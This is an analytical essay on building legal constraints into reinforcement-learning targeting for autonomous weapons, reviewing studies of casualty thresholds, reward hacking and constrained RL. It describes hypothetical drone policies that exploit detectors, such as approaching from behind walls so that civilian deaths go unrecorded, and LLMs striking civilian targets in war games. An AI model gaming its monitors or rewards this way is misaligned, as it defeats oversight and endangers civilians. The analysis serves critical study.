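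Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the distinction module works and that someone can build the module that lists the options. They expect a distinction module that identifies people taking a direct part in hostilities to be harder to build than one that identifies military aircraft. They consider scoring advantage and harm the key technical and moral challenge and the most controversial part of the model. They leave the commander responsible for the attack, regardless of how much the system does.

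Kwik and colleagues use a linear proportionality test, in which an option is legal if its incidental harm divided by its military advantage is at most $p$. Option C and the attack worth five points both have a ratio of 0.2, so either both pass or both fail. Neither paper gives $p$ a value.

The 2023 paper rewrites the test using a score for civilian welfare, which falls as harm rises. An option passes if its advantage is at most $p$ times that score. This reverses the rule, so a weapon programmed with the printed formula could attack a worthless target but not a very valuable one when the harm was the same. The reversal is presumably a slip, because the paper's verbal description agrees with the earlier formula.

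Two of the other formulas have subtler problems:

- The Article 57(3) test in the 2023 version compares only options with equal advantage scores. If the scores are decimals from a trained model, two will hardly ever be exactly equal, and the test will almost never exclude anything. The earlier version asks only for approximate equality.
- The minimisation test selects the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which may not be the lowest harm. An attack worth 100 points with four expected deaths has a ratio of 0.04, and one worth 60 points with three expected deaths has a ratio of 0.05. The test rejects the attack that would kill fewer people. That may be a defensible choice if the lost advantage matters enough, but the formula makes it without asking whether the less harmful attack would have been good enough.

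Better formulas could fix these faults, but the influence of the advantage score is harder to remove. An inflated score helps an option pass the proportionality test (in its earlier form), the minimisation test and the commander's minimum requirements, and then raises its final ranking. A learning system that controlled what the evaluation module observed would have a strong incentive to inflate that score.

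### How far experts agree

Training the scoring module on human judgements would work best if the humans broadly agreed. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested for such agreement among 289 academic experts on the law or ethics of war from eleven countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 Americans without special expertise.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* describes the design. Each participant read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. Those who considered the target legitimate could then say one of four things about civilian casualties:

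- the attack is permitted only if it poses no risk to human life;
- it is permitted with any number of casualties;
- it is permitted up to a number that the participant specified;
- they could not offer a reasoned answer.

To assess reliability, the researchers checked whether participants gave similar answers to the same case, allowed more casualties for a more valuable target, and ignored irrelevant details. They tested the last by varying the order of the two targets, showing some participants a number beforehand that might influence their estimate, and describing the attack as either planned or already over.

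Unlike the lay participants, the experts and officers understood the principle in the abstract and responded to the target's value. But neither group reached what the researchers considered reasonable agreement on how many casualties were permitted. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* adds that Americans and non-Americans differed considerably in how much they agreed among themselves, and that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the missing quantity as a coefficient that would convert military value into permitted deaths, and said that "nobody can actually say what this number should be." This coefficient is $p$ in the targeting model.

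An earlier experiment suggests one source of such differences. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 practising lawyers and legal academics to assess a planned targeted killing. Each participant read one of sixteen randomly assigned versions of the plan, which combined four levels of importance for its goal with four levels of severity for its infringement of rights. Participants were more likely to call the plan proportional when the goal was more important or the infringement less severe.

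Their judgments also varied with their politics. Excluding the two extremes of the political scale, the probability of calling a given operation proportional was 90.9% among hawks, 78.1% among centrists and 52.1% among doves. The researchers found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to the facts. The two groups seemed to start from different positions and adjust in the same direction. The link with politics is a correlation, and the study concerned a broader kind of proportionality than the rule on civilian casualties.

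Both experiments suggest that experts agree that the curve $f$ should rise but disagree about how high it should be. The choice of annotators would then largely determine how many deaths a weapon would be allowed to cause. Averaging their answers would not resolve the disagreement. If half a panel would accept two deaths and the other half twenty, the average is eleven, which nobody on the panel proposed.

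Disagreement does not prove that no correct limit exists, since people can disagree about questions that have answers. But there is no independent benchmark for checking these answers, because the judgements are moral and legal. *In Bello Proportionality* (De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) called the original study "disturbing" and examined its philosophical implications. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, concludes that the focus should be on how armed forces decide whether to attack and how they investigate the harm afterwards.

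Designers could also use a strict curve that nearly everyone on a varied panel accepts. The weapon would forgo some attacks that a reasonable commander could lawfully order, but it would rarely carry out an attack whose correctly estimated harm was clearly excessive. This suits a standard that leaves many middle cases in dispute. Drawing the curve would require judgements about far more than two targets, though, and if enough panel members answered "no risk to human life", the curve would be zero everywhere.

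### Cut-offs that armies have used

Armed forces have written down casualty numbers despite this disagreement. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2012 instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* sets out five levels of analysis for planners. They check the target and look for civilian buildings within range of the weapon's effects. If they find any, they consider whether another weapon, fuse or direction of attack would reduce the danger. At the fifth level they estimate casualties from tables of how many people typically occupy each kind of building by day and by night. If the estimate is above the cut-off set for the operation, a more senior authority must decide whether to strike.

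The cut-off determines who approves an attack, not whether the attack is proportionate or lawful. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them.

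A more contested example comes from the war in Gaza. For *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation in the Israeli magazine +972, Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Two of them said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant marked by an AI system called Lavender, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The officers also said the army often attacked the men at home, where they were easier to find.

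The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants and that its information systems only helped analysts. It also said that its procedures require an individual assessment of the advantage and expected harm for each target, and that it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive. The public cannot check the unnamed officers' account against the army's records.

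If the officers' account is accurate, the allowances formed a crude version of $f$, with one step for junior militants and a much higher one for commanders. Rank would have replaced an assessment of what each attack would achieve. The allowance would also have removed one reason to wait until a junior militant was away from his family, since the deaths expected at home were already within the limit.

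The American cut-off and the reported Israeli allowances both apply to people, who can refuse an attack below the number or look for a less harmful method. A policy that maximises reward under a limit does neither unless its designers add a reward or constraint for doing so. Otherwise, it selects whichever attack within the limit has the highest reward.

### Choosing the least harmful option

A perfect $f$ would still not be enough, because Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce harm that is not excessive. Suppose a long-range launcher is worth 20 points if destroyed. Its destruction is never certain, so each option has a slightly lower expected advantage:

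| Option | Expected advantage | Expected deaths | Deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 19 | 1.9 | 1.95 |
| Small missile now | 18 | 0.6 | 1.90 |
| Small missile in five minutes | 17.5 | 0.1 | 1.87 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four options are within the limit, so a drone that maximises advantage drops the bomb. This choice passes the encoded test for proportionality but breaks the duty to minimise harm, since waiting five minutes would save nearly two lives for a small loss of advantage.

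The designers could fix this by ranking the permitted options by harm. Ranking by harm alone would make the drone always hold fire, so the ranking has to include the advantage too. The designers could shortlist the options that keep at least 90% of the best permitted advantage, and have the drone choose the least harmful of them. All three attacks then make the shortlist, and the drone fires the missile after five minutes. If the designers require 95% instead, only the bomb makes the shortlist. Changing this threshold, which stands in for the word "feasible", from 90% to 95% adds 1.8 expected deaths.

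A penalty on harm is less sensitive to the exact number here. If the drone maximises $a - \lambda h$ among the options within the limit, any penalty weight $\lambda$ between 1 and 175 makes it wait five minutes and use the missile. The limit also rules out excessive attacks that too low a weight would permit. Combining a proportionality limit with a penalty on harm below it therefore follows the treaty more closely than using either alone.

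But the drone can rank only the options it has after the commander has chosen to launch it. The Red Cross argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse failing to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a human-guided missile would have let someone cancel the strike when children appeared, or if another method would have allowed a warning to residents, the commander may have had to choose that instead.

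The drone can also wait until a less harmful option is gone. Suppose it finds an unloaded launcher in an open field, and destroying it there is worth 10 points, with 0.1 expected deaths. An hour later the crew will park it beside the flats and load it to fire at a town. Destroying it will then be worth 20 points, with two expected deaths. If the reward equals the military advantage, minus a penalty of three points per death, the drone scores 14 by waiting and 9.7 by attacking at once. When it fires, the harm is within the allowance, and a less harmful attack may no longer be available. But a commander who knew the drone would wait for this reason would have failed to take an obvious precaution. Designers can remove the incentive in this case by giving the drone 10 points for destroying the launcher, whenever it does so.

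Ranking by harm can worsen the problem of unrecorded harm. A drone might be able to approach the launcher in the school yard from the north or the south. From the north, the wall hides the children, so the drone estimates no deaths although three are likely. From the south, the yard is visible and the drone can wait until the children have gone inside, which leaves 0.2 expected deaths. If both estimates are within the limit, a drone without the ranking takes the approach with the higher reward, which may be the southern one. A drone with the ranking takes the northern approach because the recorded harm is lower, even if the southern approach has a slightly higher reward.

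The designers could prevent this by making the drone assume that any area its camera cannot see contains the usual number of people for that place and time, much as American planners do with buildings. The northern approach would then count as the more dangerous one during school hours. But the usual number would be far too low on a day when the school was sheltering several hundred displaced people.

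## What do experiments show about constraints and gaming?

The drone examples describe what the best policy would do, assuming that training finds it. Experiments can show whether real training algorithms find such loopholes, and whether a penalty or a constraint removes them. Researchers have run relevant experiments on a simulated cleaning robot, video-game characters, simulated walking robots and language models. None of these systems is a weapon, and most of the tasks are toy problems.

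### A robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small test in which the loophole is known in advance. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells containing four units of dirt and one bin. It can vacuum up one unit at a time and empty it into the bin, or put a rug over the dirt. The score is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a sensor, which is 20 at the start and 24 at most. Osei wants the dirt in the bin, but the robot's reward depends only on the sensor.

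Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts. One always covered the dirt and averaged a sensor score of 24.0 with no deliveries. The other always took the dirt to the bin and averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries. The sensor score therefore rewards hiding the dirt about as much as cleaning it up.

Osei then trained a neural network to estimate the long-run score of each action, using changes in the sensor's count as the reward. After 500 practice episodes of 40 steps each, the robot covered two units of dirt and delivered none. A second robot, trained for 800 episodes, also lost two points each time it covered dirt and another two if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended.

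| Training | Sensor score | Units delivered | Units covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Sensor reward with penalties | 23 | 2 | 0 |

Judged by sensor scores alone, the two robots did equally well. The penalty stopped the robot from covering dirt because each rug now earned one point and lost two. Osei calls the method constrained, but the penalty weight stays fixed throughout training, so the experiment tests a well-chosen penalty, not an algorithm that adjusts the penalty to meet a limit.

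Besides the penalty, Osei gave the second robot 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning and drew half of every training batch from them. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these recordings, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the first robot's level. The penalty removed the reason to hide dirt, but the demonstrations seem to have been necessary to teach the robot to deliver it. Osei doesn't report a robot trained with demonstrations and no penalty, which would help separate the two effects. Both robots trained and performed on a single layout.

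### Counting every trick

In this grid, the cost that Osei penalises is exactly the difference between what the sensor rewards and what the robot achieves. Over any episode,

$$\text{rise in sensor score} = \text{units delivered} + \text{cost}$$

where the cost is one for each unit covered, plus one if the robot is carrying dirt at the end. The proof goes through everything that can happen to a unit of dirt:

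- If the robot delivers it, the sensor score rises by one when the robot picks it up, and the number of deliveries rises by one at the bin.
- If the robot covers it, the sensor score and the cost each rise by one.
- If the robot picks it up and never delivers it, the sensor score and the cost again each rise by one.
- If the robot never touches it, nothing changes on either side.

The penalised robot raised the sensor score by three, from 20 to 23, but delivered only two units of dirt to the bin, a gap of one. It had not covered any dirt, so on the published figures it must have ended the episode with one unit still inside it and another on the floor. Osei nevertheless writes that the final policy is free of both concealment and abandonment.

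Osei attributes the unfinished work to clumsy navigation near the edges of the grid, and that may be right. But two features of the training could also have weakened the penalty for carrying dirt at the end. The network receives the state of the grid, the robot's position and whether it is carrying anything, but not the time, so it cannot tell that an episode is about to finish. The discount factor is 0.95, so a penalty of two that is 14 steps away counts as

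$$2 \times 0.95^{14} \approx 0.98$$

which is slightly less than the one point the robot earns immediately for picking up the dirt. The drone that fires beside the flats benefits from the same weakness when the damage assessment arrives late.

The figures for the first robot are also slightly inconsistent. Osei reports that its score rose by two, matching a cost of two, but a final score of 23 is a rise of three. Either the final score should be 22, or the robot was carrying a third unit and its cost should be three. The proof doesn't depend on this, but the published check of the identity is weaker than it appears.

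If the identity holds, a strict limit on cost gives a strong guarantee. With a cap of $K$ in every episode,

$$\text{units delivered} \ge \text{rise in sensor score} - K$$

and with $K = 0$, every point the robot gains on the sensor stands for a unit of dirt in the bin. Osei suggests enforcing the cap by blocking actions or ending episodes early, but has not tried it. Blocking the rug would be easy. To prevent undelivered dirt, the program would have to stop the robot from picking anything up unless it had time to reach the bin, which requires a shield's ability to look ahead.

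Osei designed the grid and knew both tricks it allowed. If the robot could also push dirt out of the sensor's view, the score would rise with no delivery and no cost, and the guarantee would fail.

### More rules, fewer good penalties

Osei's robot had two tricks to avoid, and a penalty of two points happened to work for both. Finding penalties that work by trial and error becomes much harder as the number of rules grows. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, in work on video game characters at Ubisoft. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a visible marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time.

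They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each rule, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker rule, all seven weights produced a character that obeyed it, and many were also good at reaching the goal. With the lava rule added, two of the 49 combinations produced a character that obeyed both rules and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

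Suitable weights may still exist, since the search covered only seven values for each rule and training can fail even with a good reward. But the number of training runs can grow quickly as rules are added. A weapon would need separate penalties for attacking civilians, attacking civilian objects, causing excessive harm and neglecting precautions. Testing every combination of seven values for each would already take 2,401 training runs.

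Roy and colleagues then switched to a Lagrangian method. They restricted the costs to yes-or-no events, such as being on lava, so that each limit is a rate people can understand. The method worked for each of five rules separately. When they imposed all five together, the character learned to obey them but failed to reach the goal. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that satisfied every rule, and could hardly improve without breaking one of them along the way.

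To fix this, they added another constraint requiring the character to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The character then met all the limits and completed the task. The method also worked with four rules on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground, after up to 50 million training steps.

A drone that obeys every rule by never firing has failed its mission but harmed nobody. Fixing this by requiring success in 99% of missions would be more worrying, because it would give success the same status as the legal rules. If a lawful attack were possible in only 80% of missions, no policy could meet both that requirement and a limit of zero unlawful attacks. The usual algorithm would keep raising both penalty weights, and the drone's behavior would depend on which rose faster.

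For the first 7.5 million steps, Roy and colleagues deliberately imposed an impossible rule that a character never touch the ground. The penalty weight grew until learning broke down. Making all the weights add up to one prevented the breakdown, but it doesn't make it possible to meet requirements that conflict.

The experiment tested whether a character obeyed rules but didn't test whether it could cheat them. The game engine detected exactly when the character was on lava, so the character couldn't gain anything by making lava look like grass. Roy and colleagues warn that a constraint with a badly designed cost can lead to unforeseen behaviour, just as a badly designed reward can.

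### Learning the rule from experts

Osei and the Ubisoft researchers had to name every behaviour they wanted to prevent. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anwar, Malik and colleagues instead tried to infer an unstated rule from demonstrations by an expert who follows it.

In one of their tests, an agent is meant to travel clockwise around a track and earns three points whenever it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar. An ordinary learning agent steps back and forth on one such tile and earns more than the expert, who goes round the track as intended. Their method starts with the points system and recordings of the expert, and then repeats three steps:

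1. It trains an agent to earn as many points as possible under the current estimate of the rule.
2. It compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's.
3. It adjusts a neural network so that the expert's actions look more permissible and the agent's look less so.

An extra term discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary. On the track, the resulting agent earned about as much reward as the expert, so the method removed the cheating without anyone having to describe it.

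An adapted imitation-learning method did equally well on the track, but it did worse when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned rules to new robots. A simulated four-legged robot earned points for moving away from its starting position. Moving backwards was easier than moving forwards, but a hidden rule forbade it to go far backwards. The researchers gave the rule that their own method learned from this robot to a simpler robot with a different task, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both reached the expert's level. With rules learned by the imitation method or a simple classifier, the new robots broke no rule but earned even less than robots that ignored the rules, apparently because those methods had forbidden too much.

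This approach addresses a weakness of hand-written costs, which can omit wrongs the designers didn't think of. If expert pilots always keep the school yard in view before firing, a drone's designers might learn from them that the approach from behind the wall is wrong. But the drone must be able to observe whatever the experts are responding to. Suppose the pilots fire from behind the wall only when a briefing has told them that the school is closed. The drone's camera shows the same wall whether the school is open or closed, so the network cannot learn when firing is permissible unless it also receives the briefing.

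The learned rule also describes what the experts do, which may differ from what the law requires. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation holds only when each action has a predictable result, which is seldom true in war.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

A constraint can also limit how strongly training optimizes an imperfect reward. Developers often train language models to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the danger that the predicted rating keeps rising after people's real preference for the answers has levelled off or started to fall.

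In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used two scores as rewards, one for how closely its wording matched a human reply and one for whether its reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. In place of human judges, they used an average of several other measures of the text's quality and variety. When they trained the model to raise either score alone, this average improved at first and then declined.

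They called the score at which the decline begins the proxy point. In their best version, training keeps the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while bringing each score to its proxy point $\theta_i$:

$$\min_\pi\ D(\pi, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \theta_i \ \text{for each score } i$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $D$ measures how far the new model has moved from it, and $J_i$ is the average of score $i$. This version did better than training with fixed weights on the two scores, after the researchers allowed both methods ten preliminary runs to find their settings. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long.

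However, setting the limits 10% higher or lower made the results worse. The best limit for one score also depended on the other score, so limits found by studying each score separately were less effective. Legal tests inside a weapon could interact similarly. A level of optimisation that is harmless for the target classifier alone might be harmful once the drone is also optimised to keep its bystander count low.

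The more serious difficulty for a weapon is knowing where the proxy fails. Moskovitz and colleagues say all the methods they tested need at least some access to the true objective. They made the search for limits more efficient by doing it within a single training run, but they still had to check the quality measure repeatedly. A drone's designers could do this in a simulator, but in a real town the decline might begin earlier, and they would have no reliable way to detect it. The quality measure is also an average, so it can hide individual failures, just as an average limit on deaths can.

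*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method of Moskovitz and colleagues as a baseline, but replaces their simple text scores with a reward model based on a language model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies whether the final policy converges. Moskovitz and colleagues could guarantee convergence only for an average over training. In the 2026 paper's formulation, both the main reward and the constrained quantities come from models trained on human comparisons of answers. A policy that meets such a limit satisfies a model's prediction of what people want, and training can exploit errors in that prediction just as it can exploit errors in a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends testing the finished system with fresh human judgements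 and adversarial prompts, whatever its reward model predicts.

### Language models choosing targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* comes closer to the subject of targeting, though it involves no training with penalties or constraints. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute had language models play six imaginary countries in an air war. In each 14-day simulation, one model controlled all six countries. Every country could take up to three actions a day from a menu of 30, plus unlimited messages.

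Half the available actions were strikes. Five were on military targets and five on objects with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations. The remaining five were on a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models and counted every strike from this last group as a breach of distinction.

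| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 5–9 | 15.3% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

LLaMA and Gemini clearly differed in the number of civilian strikes they made, but GPT-4o's number was not statistically distinguishable from either. The number of civilian strikes did not clearly differ between wars set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

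Each model averaged about five strikes on civilians in the simulations where it made any. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they began to attack civilians, and much less in how many attacks followed. How long a test runs also matters. If Drinkall had stopped each simulation after four days, the results would have shown no attacks on civilians by Gemini.

All three models also attacked an average of 14 to 18 dual-use objects per simulation. Such attacks can be lawful, so Drinkall counted them separately. Drinkall also gave each type of strike a casualty figure based on three of the deadliest recent examples. A bridge counted as 5 deaths and a hospital as 210. The average casualty figure for the dual-use and civilian strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are rough. For example, the main table lists 86 deaths for a refugee camp,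 while the appendix lists 64. Drinkall recommends using them only to compare models.

The experiment doesn't show whether written rules would have reduced the attacks. Drinkall told the models to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives, but gave them no rules of humanitarian law and didn't run a version that included them. Drinkall also describes earlier work by Mavi and colleagues, who gave language models openly unlawful orders and measured how often the models refused. A model that refuses such an order might still choose an unlawful target on its own after ten days of simulated war.

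These attacks were not specification gaming, because no reward function pushed the models towards them and nothing disguised the targets as lawful. The menu described the strike on the refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm". A simple filter that removed the five civilian strikes from the menu would have reduced the count to zero. For the remaining strikes on bridges, ports and power stations, somebody would still have to judge military use, expected harm and military advantage.

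Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and that the study had no human players for comparison. The three models are also no longer among the most advanced. The results are a reason to test language models over long simulations before letting them propose targets, but they are not an estimate of how often current models would break the law.

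### How far this is from a weapon

Osei's robot chooses among six actions using 126 numbers that describe its surroundings without error, while a drone works from camera images of people who may be hiding, moving or trying to deceive it. More importantly, the programs that counted violations in these experiments could always recognise them. Osei's program registered every rug, the game engine stored the lava's location, and Drinkall's menu labelled the hospital as a hospital. But a drone can influence whether the system recognises a violation.

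A small change to Osei's grid would test this. The program could apply the two-point penalty for a rug only if a camera in one corner detected the robot laying it, and a wall could hide some of the dirt from that camera. If the camera detects a rug with probability $p$, covering a unit of dirt earns $1 - 2p$ points on average, so the robot gains by hiding dirt whenever $p$ is below one half. Raising the penalty to ten would lower that threshold to one in ten, but covering dirt behind the wall would still earn a full point. Osei has published the code, so other researchers could test whether the penalised robot learns to use rugs only where the camera can't detect them.

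## Could any formulation rule out every unlawful solution?

The cost function in Osei's grid covered every trick available to the cleaning robot, but nobody can guarantee the same for a weapon in a town. The weapon's designers write tests for the unlawful behaviour they can foresee and measure, and other unlawful behaviour, called the remainder, may pass all of them.

### The argument in steps

Let $U$ be the set of unlawful behaviours open to the weapon, and let $T_1, \dots, T_n$ be the sets of behaviours that pass each encoded test. The remainder is

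$$M = U \cap T_1 \cap \dots \cap T_n$$

The argument that no formulation can remove it has five steps:

1. The weapon can apply only its encoded tests, because it cannot evaluate the law directly.
2. Penalties, limits and shields determine how strictly it obeys those tests.
3. Even perfect obedience leaves the whole remainder available, since nothing in it fails a test.
4. Designers can therefore shrink the remainder only by improving the tests or adding new ones.
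5. The remainder is empty only if every unlawful behaviour fails at least one test.

Nallur (2020) describes a similar condition in his survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*. He calls a machine "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with every situation, including those its designer did not anticipate. He considers it a basic weakness of rule-based systems that designers must decide in advance which rules to include.

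Step 2 is too simple, because the choice of formulation matters more than it implies. Replacing an average limit with a limit on each strike changes which behaviours pass, and so does adding a shield that accounts for where a bus could be in 20 seconds. The argument still holds, because these changes improve the tests themselves.

However, no formulation can separate two situations in which the weapon receives the same data. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to purely civilian use. Suppose an identical bus is still carrying soldiers, and headquarters knows which is which but the drone's data doesn't show it. Any rule the drone applies must treat the two buses alike, so it either permits an unlawful attack on the first or forbids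 a possibly lawful attack on the second. If nobody could have known that the first bus had returned to civilian use, attacking it might be a lawful mistake. The unlawful solutions that remain come from facts that people know or could find out but that the weapon's tests leave out.

### Where the gaming goes

The drone examples show a different opening under each formulation:

| Formulation | What the policy exploits | Example | Does the attack pass the test? |
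|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | The price | Destroys a civilian house because the launchers this exposes are worth more than the penalty | No |
| Limit on the average | The average | Uses harmless missions to make room for an attack beside the flats | Yes |
| Limit on each strike | The splitting of attacks | Replaces one forbidden bomb with three small missiles | Yes |
| Cut-off on a detector's score | The choice of where to search | Hunts where the detector wrongly flags more civilian vehicles | Yes |
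| Shield or governor | The labels | Approaches from behind a wall, so that the camera counts no children | Yes |
| Harm limit that rises with advantage | The advantage score | Approaches at an angle from which the launcher looks more valuable | Yes |

The attack on the house is not part of the remainder, because it fails the test and the drone attacks despite the penalty. A strict limit or a shield would stop it. Designers can address averaging and splitting by counting harm over a better unit, although lawyers disagree about what that unit should be. The other openings depend on what the weapon observes, so counting harm differently does not close them. A weapon that combines several formulations can have several of these openings at once. For example, a shield that limits the harm of each strike is vulnerable to both splitting and false labels.

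### A remainder that the policy never chooses

A defender of these systems could reply that a remainder does no harm if the weapon never uses it. Let $L$ be the lawful policies that pass every test. The best policy stays out of the remainder if

$$\max_{\pi \in M} J_R(\pi) < \max_{\pi \in L} J_R(\pi)$$

Suppose the northern approach, behind the school wall, takes eight minutes longer than the southern one, and each extra minute subtracts a tenth of a point. When the yard is empty, the southern approach earns 10 points and the northern one 9.2, so the drone scores higher by not hiding behind the wall.

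At break time, the drone's camera shows thirty children from the south, and the tests forbid the shot. Waiting twenty minutes for the children to go inside lowers the score to 8, so the drone now scores higher by approaching from the north, where it can't see them. The test that protects the children when they are visible therefore creates an incentive to avoid seeing them. Designers can sometimes remove this incentive, for example by giving the same reward for destroying a launcher no matter when the drone does it. But they would have to do this for every situation in which the tests block the lawful way of earning points.

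### When a proxy cannot be gamed

A stronger guarantee would be that improving the score can never make the behaviour worse, whatever route training takes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one, has this property. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

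$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can never lose more by neglecting the kitchen than it gains in the other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. As a rough guide, designers can leave things out if their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing they include.

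A weapon's cost function could easily fail this condition. If it counts deaths from the blast but not deaths from a resulting power cut, it ranks a strike that kills one person in the blast and fifty hospital patients through the power cut above a strike that kills two people in the blast and nobody else.

The main theorem is much stricter. If the weapon can choose from all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does. The only exceptions are useless cases where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

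The reason is easiest to see if the drone can choose a policy at random at the start of a mission. To be unhackable, the two rewards must have the same best and worst policies. Rescale both so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 10, and suppose that waiting scores 4 on the proxy but 7 on the true reward. A lottery with a 55% chance of the best policy and a 45% chance of the worst scores 5.5 on both, which is better than waiting on the proxy but worse on the true reward. Such a lottery is impossible only if every policy, including waiting, has the same score on both scales.

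Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for policies that do not draw lots at the start but may randomise each action. The theorem also holds if we consider only policies close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. If a shield removes some actions, the drone can still draw lots between the policies that remain, so the same argument applies to them.

If the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not simply the true reward in another form. This includes cases where designers rule out random choices and the model has finitely many states and actions. But designers would need to know the true reward to find such a proxy, and for a weapon that means knowing which attacks are unlawful.

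### What a strict limit needs

The theorem concerns rankings, but a limit doesn't require a correct ranking. Suppose the true cost is the number of unlawful attacks and the encoded cost is the number the system records. If the system records the same share of unlawful attacks everywhere, the two costs rank all policies the same way. But suppose it records every unlawful attack in the open and only 20% of those behind a wall. A policy with one unlawful attack in the open then has an encoded cost of 1, while a policy with two behind the wall has an encoded cost of 0.4 on average, so the encoded cost ranks the policy with more unlawful attacks as better.

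Now suppose the designers limit the recorded average to $d$, and let $p_{\min}$ be the lowest chance, in any situation, that the system records an unlawful attack. Recorded attacks are at least $p_{\min}$ times the true number, and false alarms only add to the record, so

$$\text{unlawful attacks per mission} \le \frac{d}{p_{\min}}$$

With a limit of 0.01 recorded attacks per mission and a lowest detection rate of 20%, the drone carries out at most 0.05 unlawful attacks per mission. If the lowest rate is 1%, the bound rises to one per mission. If the system records nothing on even one approach, there is no bound.

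A limit of exactly zero would exclude every unlawful attack as long as $p_{\min}$ was above zero, however unevenly the system recorded them. Meeting that condition is far easier than designing an unhackable reward. In practice, though, the simulator would have to run enough missions for rare detections to occur, and a drone with imperfect sensors could guarantee zero wrong targets only by never firing. The formula still implies that designers should improve detection where it is worst, because an average detection rate of 99% gives little protection if the policy can seek out the remaining 1%.

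### More training, wider gap

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. Their theorem also counts proxies as hackable because of good behaviour that training is unlikely to discover. For example, they write that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way.

But they also describe experiments in which the gap appeared as training continued. Pan and colleagues built imperfect rewards for several simulated environments and found hacking in five of nine settings. In some of the experiments they cite, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Moskovitz and colleagues later found that the quality of GPT-2's replies rose and declined in a similar way. Good behaviour halfway through training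 is therefore weak evidence of how the finished policy will behave.

An earlier theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell helps explain the decline. If a proxy covers only some of the things people care about, optimising it can make the true reward arbitrarily low, under assumptions that include diminishing returns. Checking targets takes time that the drone could spend attacking, so if the reward counts only attacks, training can keep cutting the checks for smaller and smaller gains.

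A simple calculation shows why a rare loophole becomes a likely one. Suppose that one in every 1,000 candidate policies hides harm from all the tests and scores higher than any lawful policy, and that the designers keep the best of $n$ candidates. The chance that they keep one from the remainder is $1 - 0.999^n$:

| Candidates tried | Chance of choosing from the remainder |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
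| 1,000 | 63% |
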